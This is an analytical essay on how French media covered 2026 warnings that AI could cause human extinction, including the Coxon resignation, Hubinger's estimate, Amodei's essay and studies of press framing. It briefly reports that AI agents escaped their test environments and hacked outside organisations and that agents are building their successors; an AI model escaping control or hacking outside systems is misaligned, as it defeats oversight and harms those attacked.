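Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's announcement, according to Le Recul's *Démission chez Anthropic*. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence.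 He thought the risk from existing models was low.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed within hours. Anusha Shah reported for Reuters, in *Le patron d'Anthropic presse les acteurs de l'IA de ralentir le développement*, that Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, then common safety standards among the leading developers, then international cooperation. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Over the summer, AI agents had left their test environments and hacked outside organisations, and he cited one of these incidents as a reason to slow down.

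### The news reports

Agence France-Presse reported the resignation on 9 September, and the stock market site Boursorama published the dispatch as *Elles "jouent avec nos vies"*. The journalist quotes Coxon's accusation, his denial that it was a marketing ploy and Hubinger's estimate. The journalist also explains what the companies call recursive self-improvement, in which a model would design its own successor beyond human control.

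Much of the rest is background that makes the warning look less eccentric. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to suspend development if it could not control the risks, arguing that a pause by one company would leave the work to less careful ones. In late July, more than a thousand people in the industry, including Amodei, had asked the American government to prepare a way to slow AI development. In August, OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks.

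The dispatch mentions that Anthropic was preparing a giant stock market flotation, but leaves readers to decide whether this matters. It quotes no sceptics, so readers see Coxon's denial without hearing from anyone who had made the accusation. The Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) is clearer because it explains that sceptics regard such warnings as part of a push to make AI products seem all-powerful, and then gives Coxon's reply.

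The magazine Entrevue rewrote the AFP text under the headline *Elles « jouent avec nos vies »*. It kept Coxon's argument that competition traps even careful companies, but left out the flotation and the denial, so its readers would not know that anyone had raised the question of money.

Le Figaro's website evidently covered the resignation, since *Cercetător în inteligență artificială*, an article on the Romanian news site Realitatea, cites it as the source of Coxon's criticism of the two companies. The article also calls Coxon a mathematician and quotes his prediction that AI systems will soon be able to break into any computer system. The AFP dispatch contains neither detail. They may come from Le Figaro's own reporting, or the Romanian journalist may have found them elsewhere.

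Technology sites also responded quickly. *Journal du Geek* described "unease at Anthropic" in the headline of an article by Olivier (2026), *« L'IA pourrait tous nous tuer »*. On the Apple news site Mac4ever, Vincent Lautier gave one of the fuller accounts in *Ce chercheur claque la porte d'Anthropic*. He included Coxon's comparison, in the Wall Street Journal, between the scientists who built the atomic bomb in a remote desert and the engineers now working on laptops in San Francisco. But the headline has Coxon accusing AI of *wanting* to kill humans, when Coxon had accused two companies of recklessness. Lautier takes the warning seriously, but he also uses the marketing frame, remarking that talk of the end of the world always makes the products look more impressive.

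Amodei's essay prompted a second round of reports. RTL's *Dario a raison* (2026), credited to AFP and the station's digital staff, mentions Altman and Musk's support in its headline. The article begins by calling the essay a new appeal for better regulation of AI, a milder request than asking the industry to slow down.

Boursorama published the Reuters report twice, once in a version by a French journalist and once in a longer machine translation, *Le directeur général d'Anthropic exhorte les entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA à ralentir*. The machine translation has the subheading "Elle va tous nous tuer" ("It is going to kill us all") in quotation marks, but in the paragraph below, Coxon says only that AI *could* kill us all.

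The Reuters reports also put Coxon's remark about everyone dying next to Amodei's most specific prediction. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take control of the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Humanity would survive that, but a hurried reader could easily think the head of Anthropic had predicted human extinction within a year.

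### The explainers

On the morning of 9 September, the popular technology site Numerama published *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA*, an explainer by Amine Baba Aissa (2026). In the headline, the site promised to explain testimony that it said was shaking Silicon Valley.

On 3 October it published a longer one, *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), supplied by The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics. The magazine We Demain ran what appears to be the same text under the title *Comment l'IA pourrait-elle provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?*.

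The academic describes five ways AI might end humanity, from the vaguest to the most precise, and thinks each is more likely than the one before. The first is that a superintelligence would do something nobody can foresee, an argument the academic finds irritatingly circular. The second is Nick Bostrom's paperclip machine. The third is a biological weapon, which seemed less remote after researchers at Stanford announced in August that they had used an AI model to make 16 new viruses. The last two are nuclear war and a slow social collapse.

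The academic objects that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power, because paperclip factories would need planning permission and campaigners would sue and block the bulldozers. This objection at least responds to Bostrom's argument, whereas AFP's explainer of June 2023 had moved on to his personal failings. However, it assumes that the machine would apply for permission. The academic considers unemployment, disinformation and social division perhaps the most credible danger, so an article about extinction ends up close to the familiar worries about AI.

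Le Grand Continent, an online review of geopolitics, translated Amodei's whole essay on the evening it appeared. In his introduction to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Louis Puel (2026) explains why the essay was a change of doctrine. In January, Amodei had called AI an existential risk but thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. By September, he was arguing for a voluntary slowdown, partly because companies were increasingly using AI to design the next AI.

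Puel writes that no laboratory had previously committed to acting alone, but he calls the measures modest. Anthropic may not have been the first, depending on whether OpenAI's suspension in August counts. Readers could check Amodei's argument for themselves, as Les Echos readers could with the pause letter in 2023, and this time they also had a commentary.

Causeur, a conservative magazine, published an explainer after the United Nations debates of late September. It distinguishes two dangers: criminals or hostile states could misuse powerful models, and AI agents could escape their makers' control. According to the explainer, headlines about "rogue" agents made readers think the machines had acquired a will of their own, when engineers had in fact trained them to reach their goals by any available means. It concludes from this that superintelligence is still far off.

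The explanation is useful but less reassuring than Causeur suggests, because people who warn of extinction are worried about exactly this kind of agent. Causeur also reports that AI agents already direct most research at the leading companies, often to create better versions of themselves, which is hard to reconcile with confidence that superintelligence is far off. The article blames Anthropic's engineers for missing an incident that it has just attributed to OpenAI.

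Entrevue published an explainer, *Pourquoi certains experts redoutent-ils que l'intelligence artificielle puisse menacer l'humanité ?*, which clearly explains the argument about badly chosen aims. The writer adds that many researchers think nobody can seriously estimate the probability of extinction. The article names no expert on either side, so readers cannot tell who holds these views or how many people do.

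### Aleteia and the "IApocalypse"

The philosopher Marianne Durano used the warnings to make a moral argument in Aleteia. She opens with a 10 percent risk that AI will exterminate humanity, then says the extinction has already begun. She argues that people have stopped having children and that robots will gradually replace the children who were never born.

Durano's evidence comes from France Inter's morning programme of 17 September, whose guest was Jean-Louis Constanza, a co-founder of Wandercraft, a French company that makes exoskeletons and humanoid robots. He made a case for robots, saying that countries had chosen AI fifty years earlier by ceasing to have children, and that they would face mass poverty unless machines took over the work. Durano presents his remarks as a symptom of a society that has given up on its future.

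Durano also reports that a new word, "IApocalypse", which combines IA, the French abbreviation for artificial intelligence, with "apocalypse", had spread in the previous few days in connection with the 10 percent figure. She takes the religious reference seriously, though others may have meant it as a joke. She compares the hope that a superintelligence will abolish death with millenarianism, the belief that the world is about to end and that a chosen few will survive. Nine years earlier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had compared belief in the Singularity to another heresy, Gnosticism.

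Durano suspects that people who warn of extinction are avoiding responsibility. She writes that engineers who describe AI as an independent being at war with humanity hide the fact that people build it and decide its purpose. She ends by asking why they don't unplug the machine if they are so afraid of it. Coxon had offered an answer, which AFP quoted. He said his colleagues at Anthropic believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first despite the danger. Durano does not discuss this answer, though she could reasonably have called it self-serving.

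Durano is both alarmed and suspicious: she treats the figure as a fact but objects to the story around it. She also remarks that Frankenstein has not aged a day. On 11 September, AgoraVox, a site for contributions from the public, ran the opinion piece *Intelligence Artificielle* (2026) under a headline question: at what probability of extinction would Frankenstein stop? Durano and the AgoraVox contributor both use Frankenstein to condemn the people building AI. Of the three outlets, only Causeur uses it to cast doubt on a fear, warning readers against imagining that the agents have intentions.

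### Atlantico, Blast and the question of who profits

Atlantico, an online opinion site, covered the warnings twice in three days. On 10 September it published a very long article, *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (Alexandre, Clech and colleagues, 2026), in which it consulted five people, including Laurent Alexandre, the economist Julien Pillot and Fabrice Epelboin. The editors labelled it "Apocalypse", but the questions in the introduction are open and concern what AI can already do and whether it could become autonomous enough to escape control.

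Two days later, Epelboin (2026), an entrepreneur and teacher who specialises in the political uses of social networks, made a direct accusation in *L'Humanité détruite par l'IA ?*. According to the headline, the excitement over Coxon's post was extremely political and not at all spontaneous. The summary is more careful and mentions only the "possibility" of a carefully orchestrated campaign, with the "presumed" aim of influencing regulation and protecting the American giants' closed models from open-source Chinese AI. Anyone who read only the headline would think the allegation had been established.

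The alleged motive depends on how companies release their models. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and charge for access, while several Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. A government that believed advanced AI could kill everyone would have good reason to restrict such downloads, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The restriction would hurt the Chinese developers and any business that relies on their models, but it would do little harm to a company that doesn't offer its own for download.

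Other reports from the same month fit this motive. Causeur says that cheap Chinese products were taking market share from expensive American ones, and Shah reports that Amodei supported measures to preserve the American lead over China. None of this shows that anyone orchestrated Coxon's post. Epelboin would need evidence such as messages between the people involved, or accounts that had coordinated to promote the post.

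The independent news site Blast asked more generally who profits from predictions of the end of the world. It argued that the existential risk, which it called deliberately vague, attracts investors' money, lets the big AI companies write the rules, and makes people forget the energy AI consumes and the jobs it threatens.

The first of these rests on the idea that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity must also be able to make its owners rich. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, so investors were an important audience. The second is plausible because governments that accept the danger will need technical advice, and the companies are well placed to give it. Large companies can also afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. The third is the distraction argument, which French readers had already seen in 2023.

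Blast groups resigning engineers, company heads who ask for safeguards and billionaires who quote the Book of Revelation together as "doomers", but they do not all profit in the same way. A company head who warns of extinction still owns shares, whereas Coxon gave his up. The charge of vagueness also fits some warnings better than others, since Hubinger had given a minimum probability and a time frame, and Amodei had named a particular kind of accident and said when he feared it might happen.

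Causeur makes a milder version of the accusation. It accepts that the company heads are worried, but says they also want everyone to slow down together, so that the careful companies do not lose out, and want to reassure investors that their products are powerful but in responsible hands. This is easier to defend than the accusations in Atlantico and Blast because it does not assume that anyone is lying.

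### What happened to the 10 percent

Hubinger's estimate was personal, it was a minimum, and it covered the next ten years. Coxon gave no percentage in the announcement and spoke of the end of the decade. Many French outlets distinguished between the two statements, and the trade site ChannelNews pointed out in *Un chercheur d'Anthropic démissionne en accusant les géants de l'IA* that Hubinger had not resigned.

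Other outlets mixed up the warnings. The headline of Matthieu Chauvin's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), on the general-interest site Planet.fr, combined Coxon's warning with Hubinger's time span. Developpez.com, a site for programmers, reported the estimate correctly in *« Nous sommes vraiment convaincus que l'IA pourrait exterminer toute l'humanité »*, but a later article there, *Le PDG d'Anthropic met en garde contre un essaim d'agents IA incontrôlable*, gave two different deadlines in a single quotation from Hubinger.

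| Source | Who gives the estimate | Risk | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, on Boursorama | Hubinger | more than 10% | *dans la décennie* ("in the decade") |
| Entrevue | Hubinger | more than 10% | the next decade |
| Le Recul | Hubinger | more than 10% | within ten years |
| We Demain | Hubinger | more than 10% | the next ten years |
| Olivier, summary | one of two researchers "linked to Anthropic" | more than 10% | the next ten years |
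| Chauvin, headline | the researcher who resigned | no figure | within ten years |
| Alexandre and colleagues, headline | company heads | 10% | none |
| Durano | Coxon | 10% | by the end of the decade |
| Developpez.com, later article | Hubinger, "who recently left" | 10%, then more than 10% | by the end of the decade, then the next decade |

Durano credits Coxon with the estimate and leaves out Hubinger, so two people's warnings appear to come from one. The exchange was striking because Hubinger, a senior employee whose job is to make AI safe, publicly agreed with a colleague who had just quit, and then kept working at the company. The later article on Developpez.com includes Hubinger but says he left, which makes his estimate look like another warning from a departing employee.

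The substitution also affects how readers who think AI companies profit from fear will judge the number, because they have more reason to discount an estimate from a current Anthropic manager than one from a man who has given up his shares. Atlantico's headline errs in the opposite direction. It attributes to the heads of Anthropic and other companies what Hubinger had called his personal opinion.

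Changing the period makes the risk larger. Ten years from September 2026 ends in September 2036, but the decade has only about four years and four months left, counting to the end of 2030. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent risk over ten years comes to roughly 4.4 percent by the end of 2030. Durano's wording puts it at 10 percent, more than double the danger that Hubinger described. If Hubinger expects most of the risk to come in the 2030s, when AI systems may be much more capable, she has exaggerated it further.

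Chauvin's headline does the reverse, adding several years to Coxon's end-of-decade warning. Atlantico's editors left out the period altogether, which makes the percentage almost impossible to assess, because a 10 percent risk over five years calls for a very different response from a 10 percent risk over a century.

AFP's wording may have contributed to the confusion. *Dans la décennie* can mean either the next ten years or the current decade, and the journalist had just quoted Coxon on "the end of the decade". A reader could assume that both men meant the same deadline. *Dans les dix ans* ("within ten years") would have prevented this.

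### The same outlets in 2023 and 2026

The closest comparison is between two AFP dispatches. The French dispatch on the extinction statement, judging by the copy printed in Cairo, opened with company heads and soon moved on to jobs and elections. The September 2026 dispatch opens with a little-known researcher and is almost entirely about the loss of control. It also mentions the flotation, while the earlier one did not mention what Altman might gain. Neither quotes a critic of the warnings.

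AFP produced another explainer, which the Quebec site Noovo Info published on 11 September 2026 as *Technologies apocalyptiques* (2026). The headline asked whether AI could kill us all, and a line promised the views of experts. AFP's June 2023 explainer had asked much the same question about four weeks after the statement, whereas this one took three days. The wording of the new headline may be Noovo Info's own, and publication in Canada is not evidence that newspapers in France used the text.

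In June 2023, a Euronews headline attributed the fear of extinction to an "activist group". In *Le PDG d'Anthropic Dario Amodei appelle les groupes d'IA à ralentir* (2026), its French service named the head of a leading AI company and referred to the "risks of super-AI" without a question mark. The editors may not have changed their minds about the danger, because the warning also came from a different source.

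The coverage also portrayed Musk differently. In March 2023, the dispatch from Paris had made him look like a rival of OpenAI, but RTL's headline described him and Altman as both supporting a third competitor.

The coverage again included French campaigners. ChannelNews quoted Pause IA as saying that people should listen when the builders of a technology admit they do not know how to control it.

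France Inter's invitation to Constanza resembles its interviews with technology entrepreneurs on its special day in February 2025. But one guest tells us little about the station's coverage in September 2026, and Durano chose the passage because it suited her argument about birth rates. Recordings of the station's morning programmes from 9 to 18 September would show whether Coxon's warning came up and who responded to it.

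## How often were the warnings treated as marketing or science fiction?

No known study counts how often French media have treated the warnings of extinction as marketing or science fiction since the pause letter. The nearest studies stop before 2023, cover only one or two French newspapers, or measure something else, such as how anxious a headline sounds. They suggest that extinction was a small part of newspaper coverage of AI. Of 22 French texts discussed above, nine use the marketing frame, the science-fiction frame or the distraction argument, but the texts were not a random sample, so the proportion can't be generalized to the French press as a whole.

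### How much did newspapers write about extinction?

The best French figures from after 2023 come from a single month of Le Figaro. In *Rethinking the relation between media and their audience*, González Arias and López García (2024) examined 290 texts that mentioned AI at least once, published in January 2024 by Le Figaro, Le Soir in Belgium, El País in Spain and Público in Portugal. They found 271 statements about risks and sorted them into 14 categories. They also recorded who made each statement, sorting the speakers into seven groups.

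No category covers extinction alone. The closest, "general disarray and uncertainty", includes threats to human survival and comparisons with nuclear bombs, but also rivalry between the United States and China and the fear that people will not adapt to rapid change.

| Newspaper | Manipulation of public opinion | Misuse of others' content | General disarray and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Figaro | 42% | 10% | 2% |
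| El País | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Público | 16% | 24% | 12% |
| Le Soir | 10% | 10% | 8% |

The 271 statements came from four newspapers, so Le Figaro's 2 percent is probably only one or two statements. Even if they concerned extinction, Le Figaro's readers read far more that month about fake news and elections. Job losses, loss of privacy and the manipulation of people's desires each made up 10 percent.

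Article authors made 35 percent of the risk statements in Le Figaro, researchers and other experts 19 percent, politicians 17 percent and representatives of technology companies 11 percent. In Le Soir, experts made 38 percent, twice their share in Le Figaro. Le Figaro's figures combine statements about extinction with those about other risks, such as disinformation, so they do not show who spoke about extinction.

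The month may have been unusual, because the World Economic Forum had just named disinformation as a leading global risk and the New York Times had recently sued OpenAI for using its articles. One AFP text in the collection reported that the Forum considered disinformation one of the greatest risks "for humanity". French articles about the pause letter had used almost the same phrase, but here it had nothing to do with extinction.

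González Arias and López García conclude that national circumstances shape how newspapers present the risks of AI. Their evidence cannot establish this because they chose one newspaper per country, and Le Figaro differs from El País in being conservative as well as French. More importantly, they counted statements that presented something as a risk, so a column in Le Figaro mocking the fear of extinction might have added nothing to their figures.

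A much larger study, *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* (Tsimpoukis, 2025), covers a period before the warnings began. Tsimpoukis analysed 13,795 articles published in nine national newspapers between January 2012 and June 2022, along with about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,000 on Facebook. Software grouped passages whose words tended to occur together, and Tsimpoukis interpreted each group as a frame.

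Risk became a prominent subject in the French press in 2015, after an open letter about autonomous weapons. From 2016 to 2019, the French government's announcements, conferences and support for start-ups accounted for 22.55 percent of the newspaper material. Another 18 percent concerned the international economy and the American and Chinese technology giants. The most common names were those of technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers and defence firms. The emphasis on investment in coverage of the Paris summit therefore continued an earlier pattern.

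Tsimpoukis also found a political divide from 2020. Le Monde, Libération, La Croix and L'Humanité shared a vocabulary of facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while Le Figaro, Les Echos and La Tribune wrote more about innovation, the economy and national policy. This is some evidence that the established French newspapers don't cover everything alike. However, that divide was over police cameras, and the papers may not have split the same way over extinction.

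The totals lean heavily towards business news. Les Echos and La Tribune supplied half of the articles, and Libération less than 5 percent. Tsimpoukis also searched for "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning" but left out the abbreviation "IA", which would have brought in many irrelevant texts. Any article that used only the abbreviation would be missing.

On Facebook, by contrast, a group of posts about the end of the world made up 5.23 percent of the material, mostly on pages about mysticism and literature. One post listed AI taking control alongside zombie attacks, mutants and extraterrestrials. Some French people had therefore come across the idea of an AI takeover as entertainment years before Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a warning about extinction. This may have made the idea harder to take seriously later.

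### Prophecy and criticism

The best-known French research on how the press criticises AI, *Robots vs algorithmes* (Crépel and Cardon, 2022), covers English-language news, not the French press. Crépel and Cardon collected 29,342 articles published from 2015 to 2019 by 27 American and 20 British news sources. A program trained on headlines they had labelled by hand identified 2,091 of the articles, or 7.1 percent, as critical of AI.

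Crépel and Cardon found two kinds of criticism. One concerns algorithms already in use, such as the software that ranks posts on Facebook, recognises faces or helps courts assess defendants. The people harmed are particular individuals or groups, and the usual complaints are bias, censorship and surveillance. The other, which they call "prophecy", concerns robots and autonomous machines that might replace, dominate or destroy people. In later slides, *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA*, Crépel (2023) adds that articles about algorithms mostly refer to the present or near future, while those about robots refer to a distant and often vague future. Algorithms accounted for 52 percent of the criticism and robots for 48 percent.

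Articles about extinction come under the label "Future of AI", which covers 18 percent of the critical articles, or about 1.3 percent of all the articles collected. The label also covers predictions that AI will make many people economically useless. The true share of articles that mention extinction may be higher, because the program judged only headlines, and an alarming article can have a neutral headline. Still, if British and American newspapers rarely put such fears in their headlines before 2020, there is no obvious reason to expect many more such headlines in French ones.

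"Prophecy" in Crépel and Cardon's sense is different from the science-fiction frame. One article in the collection, from the website of the British newspaper the Express, reported an expert's warning that AI could destroy humanity within decades. This counts as prophecy, but the headline repeats the warning without calling it a fantasy. An article mocking the same expert would use many of the same words, so software that groups articles by vocabulary could easily put the two together.

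The word also implies a judgement, since people tend to think prophets have no evidence. The distinction was easier to defend in 2019, when the harmful algorithms existed and the autonomous machines mostly did not. An article about the AI agents that escaped control in the summer of 2026 would fit both of Crépel and Cardon's categories.

Crépel later applied a similar method to France as part of Shaping AI, a research project covering Germany, Canada, France and the United Kingdom. *Reclaiming artificial intelligence accounts* (Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel, 2024) examines French newspapers from 2011 to the start of 2021 and describes four typical kinds of story. The first promises spectacular progress, often through a contest such as the victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over a champion of the board game Go. The second advertises practical applications, such as medical devices from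 French start-ups. The third reports complaints about a particular system, such as Parcoursup, the platform that allocates university places. The fourth, which the paper calls "abstract critiques", would usually include warnings of extinction. These articles deal with the fate of humanity and civilisation and mention few French people or institutions.

Gourlet and colleagues argue that the abstract critiques and the spectacular promises reinforce each other, because both present AI as a single, overwhelming power. Their argument resembles the marketing frame but doesn't assume a bad motive. A scientist with nothing to sell could still make AI companies look powerful by warning about their products. The three researchers prefer complaints about particular systems because the people affected can organise, sue or demand changes. That is a good reason to report such complaints, but it doesn't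 help determine whether AI could cause extinction, which by its nature could have no past victims.

### Science fiction and marketing in the French press

Anne Bellon and Julia Velkovska came closer to studying the two frames. According to Orange's *Controversies around AI from ethical questions to legal regulation*, an English summary of their work, they analysed 35,237 articles published in French newspapers and magazines between 2000 and 2019, along with 17 interviews, including 11 with scientists and four with journalists. The number of articles about AI rose from 700 in 2000 to 7,288 in 2018.

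The paper found that French journalists often referred to popular science fiction, mostly to emphasise how much AI would change the world. A reporter might mention *The Terminator* to make a new robot sound momentous, for example. Gaspard Koenig did almost the opposite when he brought up science fiction to argue that a fear was old and baseless.

The same problem affects the marketing frame. Bellon and Velkovska observed that newspapers sometimes repeated the sales talk of the largest technology companies, while a newspaper that uses the marketing frame accuses companies of producing sales talk. A simple search for the words "marketing" and "science fiction" would therefore group credulous articles with suspicious ones. INA's word counts also have this weakness.

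In Orange's summary, a note about the pause letter puts "major risks for humanity" in quotation marks. This is the loose translation that news outlets had used in March 2023, so it appears even in research on how the media portray AI.

Scholars have also blurred the line between warnings about existential risks and warnings about autonomous weapons. Crépel and Cardon describe a 2015 open letter, signed by Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky, as a warning about existential risks. Tsimpoukis describes what seems to be the same letter as a warning about autonomous weapons. A ban on such weapons would not address most of the argument about superintelligence, so a study of how the press treats extinction would need to separate the two subjects.

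The most direct academic discussion of the marketing frame concerns Spain. For *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (2026), García-Orosa, González-Arias and two colleagues collected 2,705 texts from Spanish digital media in the first year after ChatGPT's launch. They suggest that some company representatives may be promoting long-term existential risks out of self-interest, which would divert attention from immediate risks and make regulation harder. They also noticed people who played down the risks and tried to discredit those who warned about them.

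García-Orosa and colleagues use the marketing frame and the distraction argument themselves when they suggest this. They may still be right, but a coder who shares a newspaper's suspicion may not recognize it as a frame. Their collection shows that a large study of the right period is feasible, and someone could repeat it with French texts.

### Did the press spread fear instead?

The French journalist Francis Pisani makes the opposite complaint, that mainstream media spread fear of AI. Some headlines from September 2026 support him. Those in Mac4ever and Boursorama were more frightening than Jacob Coxon's words justified.

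Earlier research on the tone of French coverage gives Pisani less support. In the French part of Shaping AI, software sorted 45,608 articles from 281 sources by tone, labelling 8,900 as promising, 4,261 as critical and the rest as neutral. Gourlet and colleagues report that the ratio of promising to critical articles stayed at roughly two to one over the decade.

The figure for critical articles is less reliable than it looks. Crépel reports that people checked 200 of the program's decisions and found 79 percent of them correct. But a program that called every article neutral would have scored 68 percent, because most of the 200 were neutral. The smallest category, evidently the critical articles, contained 16. The program found about nine of them and wrongly added about ten others. Fewer than half of the articles it called critical were critical, so the exact ratio is unreliable. It identified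 promising articles much better, and was right about roughly three in four.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) measured something closer to Pisani's complaint. It scored 1,682 headlines about AI for "AI anxiety". The headlines came from ten newspapers in five countries, including Le Monde and the regional daily Ouest-France. They date from June 2022 to May 2023, which includes the pause letter and the first two days of coverage of the extinction statement. The score was based on features such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether it does something human, whether the headline refers to an uncertain future and whether it mentions dangers such as machines escaping human control.

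The average score rose by 10.59 percent after the launch of ChatGPT. In the five regional newspapers it rose by 61.41 percent, while in the five national ones it fell by 6.82 percent. Le Monde's score fell by 9.10 percent, and over the whole year it was among the three least anxious titles. Ouest-France published too few headlines about AI for a reliable result. Both groups' scores began to fall in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, whereas one would expect them to rise if the letter had set off a wave of frightening headlines.

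Pisani could reply that the average tone doesn't show how many headlines were alarming. Le Monde published at least roughly five times as many headlines about AI after ChatGPT as before, so its readers may have seen many more alarming ones even if the average headline was calmer.

The score also rests on a disputed assumption. Sanguinetti and Palomo treat anxiety about AI as a symptom of misunderstanding the technology, and cite as an example Yuval Noah Harari's statement that AI might destroy our civilisation. An accurate headline about the extinction statement would therefore count as anxious. The nine features are also only weakly consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.587, when researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. The result for Le Monde is mild evidence that the newspaper did not become more sensational, but it doesn't show whether its readers were more frightened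 than they should have been.

Pisani and the people who complain about dismissive coverage may both be right, even about the same outlet, because an editor can publish an agency dispatch with a frightening headline and an interview with a scornful sceptic on the same day.

### A scheme for coding the articles

A fair count needs rules that two people working separately would usually apply the same way. These five codes are enough to classify most of the French texts discussed above.

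- **Endorses:** the writer accepts that the danger is real and wants readers to take it seriously.
- **Reports neutrally:** the writer sets out the warning, with or without critics, and leaves the judgement to readers.
- **Marketing frame, science-fiction frame and distraction argument:** three separate codes, each given only when the writer or the main guest adopts that view.

A text can receive more than one of the last three codes. If a reporter only quotes a critic who uses a frame, as O'Brien did in May 2023, the coder still marks the text as neutral and notes the quotation separately.

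The coder also needs to record who is speaking, so that a guest's opinion is not counted as the newspaper's. Copies of the same dispatch count once. Each text must come from a French outlet or AFP, and a warning about extinction or loss of control must be one of its main subjects. That last rule excludes Luc Julia's February 2026 interview, which was about the limits of AI, and Libération's interview with Éric Sadin, who feared something other than extinction or loss of control.

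| Text | Who speaks | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch from Paris, March 2023, probably AFP | agency journalist | neutral, marketing quoted |
| Koenig, Les Echos | columnist | science fiction |
| Innerarity, Esprit | outside author | marketing, science fiction, distraction |
| Noonan, Courrier international | foreign columnist | endorses |
| Grallet and Pons | two guests in a debate | neutral |
| AFP in English, May 2023 | agency journalist | neutral, marketing quoted |
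| AFP in French, May 2023 | agency journalist | neutral |
| AFP explainer, June 2023 | agency journalist | science fiction |
| Casilli, Libération | guest | marketing |
| Mensch, Le Monde, February 2026 | guest | marketing, science fiction, distraction |
| AFP on Coxon, September 2026 | agency journalist | neutral, marketing quoted |
| Lautier, Mac4ever | site's journalist | marketing |
| RTL on Amodei | station and agency | neutral |
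| The Conversation, on Numerama | academic | neutral |
| Puel, Le Grand Continent | review's own writer | neutral |
| Causeur | magazine | marketing, science fiction |
| Entrevue, explainer | magazine | neutral |
| Durano, Aleteia | philosopher | endorses |
| Alexandre and colleagues, Atlantico | five guests | neutral |
| Epelboin, Atlantico | guest | marketing |
| Blast | site | marketing, distraction |
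| AgoraVox | member of the public | endorses |

### What the 22 texts have in common

Ten of the texts are neutral, three endorse the warning, and nine use at least one of the other codes. Seven use the marketing frame, five the science-fiction frame and three the distraction argument. Three more dispatches mention the suspicion that the warnings are hype or marketing without adopting it.

News reports treat the warnings as marketing or science fiction much less often than other texts do. Of the six news reports in the table, four of them agency dispatches, only Vincent Lautier's on Mac4ever does so, compared with half of the 16 columns, interviews, debates, explainers and essays. Whether French coverage seems dismissive may therefore depend largely on whether a reader looks at the news pages or the opinion pages.

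For example, the texts in the table from the three national dailies (Les Echos, Libération and Le Monde) all use at least one of the frames, but one is a column and the other two are interviews. Someone who read only these would conclude that French dailies dismissed the warnings, without having seen any reports by their technology correspondents.

Writers who treat the warnings as marketing do not always reject the danger. Lautier took Coxon seriously, and Causeur accepted that the company heads were worried. A count that groups these two with Arthur Mensch, who dismissed the extreme risks altogether, measures suspicion about motives, which is broader than disbelief in the danger.

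The framing may have changed over time. Three of the nine texts from 2023 use the science-fiction frame, compared with one of the twelve from September and October 2026. The marketing frame went from two of nine to four of twelve. These shifts would make sense, because by 2026 AI systems could do many things that had sounded like fiction in 2023, and the companies issuing warnings were preparing to sell shares to the public. But the numbers are so small that a handful of other articles could reverse the trend.

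Several of the coding decisions are debatable. Causeur's remark about Frankenstein is a weak example of the science-fiction frame, and it is the only one from autumn 2026. Marianne Durano was as suspicious as she was alarmed, so another coder might not count her as endorsing the warning. Koenig claimed that the signatories had overlooked the real danger, which is close to the distraction argument, but he did not accuse them of drawing attention away from it.

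The scheme also has no code for people who reject a warning on grounds other than profit, films or present harms. When Yann LeCun spoke of "a new obscurantism" in Le Monde, for example, he was calling a slowdown hostile to science. A coder might have to class this as neutral, though it is one of the strongest attacks on a pause. A full study would need a sixth code for such objections, including the simple argument that the technology cannot do what the signatories fear.

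The choice of texts affects the result even more than the coding does. Many of these texts came to attention because they were free to read, were cited by another writer, or contained something striking. The table includes nothing from Le Figaro or television, while AFP wrote or probably wrote five of the 22 texts. It also omits short news items discussed above only for a headline or for how they reported Evan Hubinger's estimate, and most of those were neutral. The nine texts that use a frame make up 41 percent of the table, but adding ten neutral news items would lower that share to 28 percent.

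A researcher with access to Europresse, the press database that both Tsimpoukis and the Shaping AI team used, could get a much better estimate. The researcher would search the two weeks after each major warning for articles that contain both a term for AI, including "IA", and a term such as "extinction", "perte de contrôle" ("loss of control") or "risque existentiel", then remove duplicates and choose articles at random. If the true share of articles using one of the frames were about 40 percent, a random sample of about 370 would normally come within five percentage points of it.

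Two people would then code the articles without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two coders who call nearly everything neutral will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed and divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. If the coders agreed on 80 percent of the articles and chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, kappa would be 0.6, which most researchers would consider acceptable but not impressive. Broadcasts would need their own sample, drawn from transcripts, because a sneer or a laugh may not show up in the words.

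## Are the warnings marketing or science fiction?

A full count would show how often French journalists treat the warnings as marketing or science fiction, but not whether the journalists are right. That depends on the arguments for those two views and on the argument that the warnings are a distraction. Each argument combines a claim that is fairly easy to support with one that is much harder to support.

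### Do AI companies profit from fear?

The marketing argument is that AI companies' warnings are not evidence of danger, because the companies gain from seeming powerful and from rules that burden their rivals. Seeming powerful helps them because investors want a technology that will transform the world. Blast and Fabrice Epelboin used versions of this argument in September 2026, as Arthur Mensch had in February.

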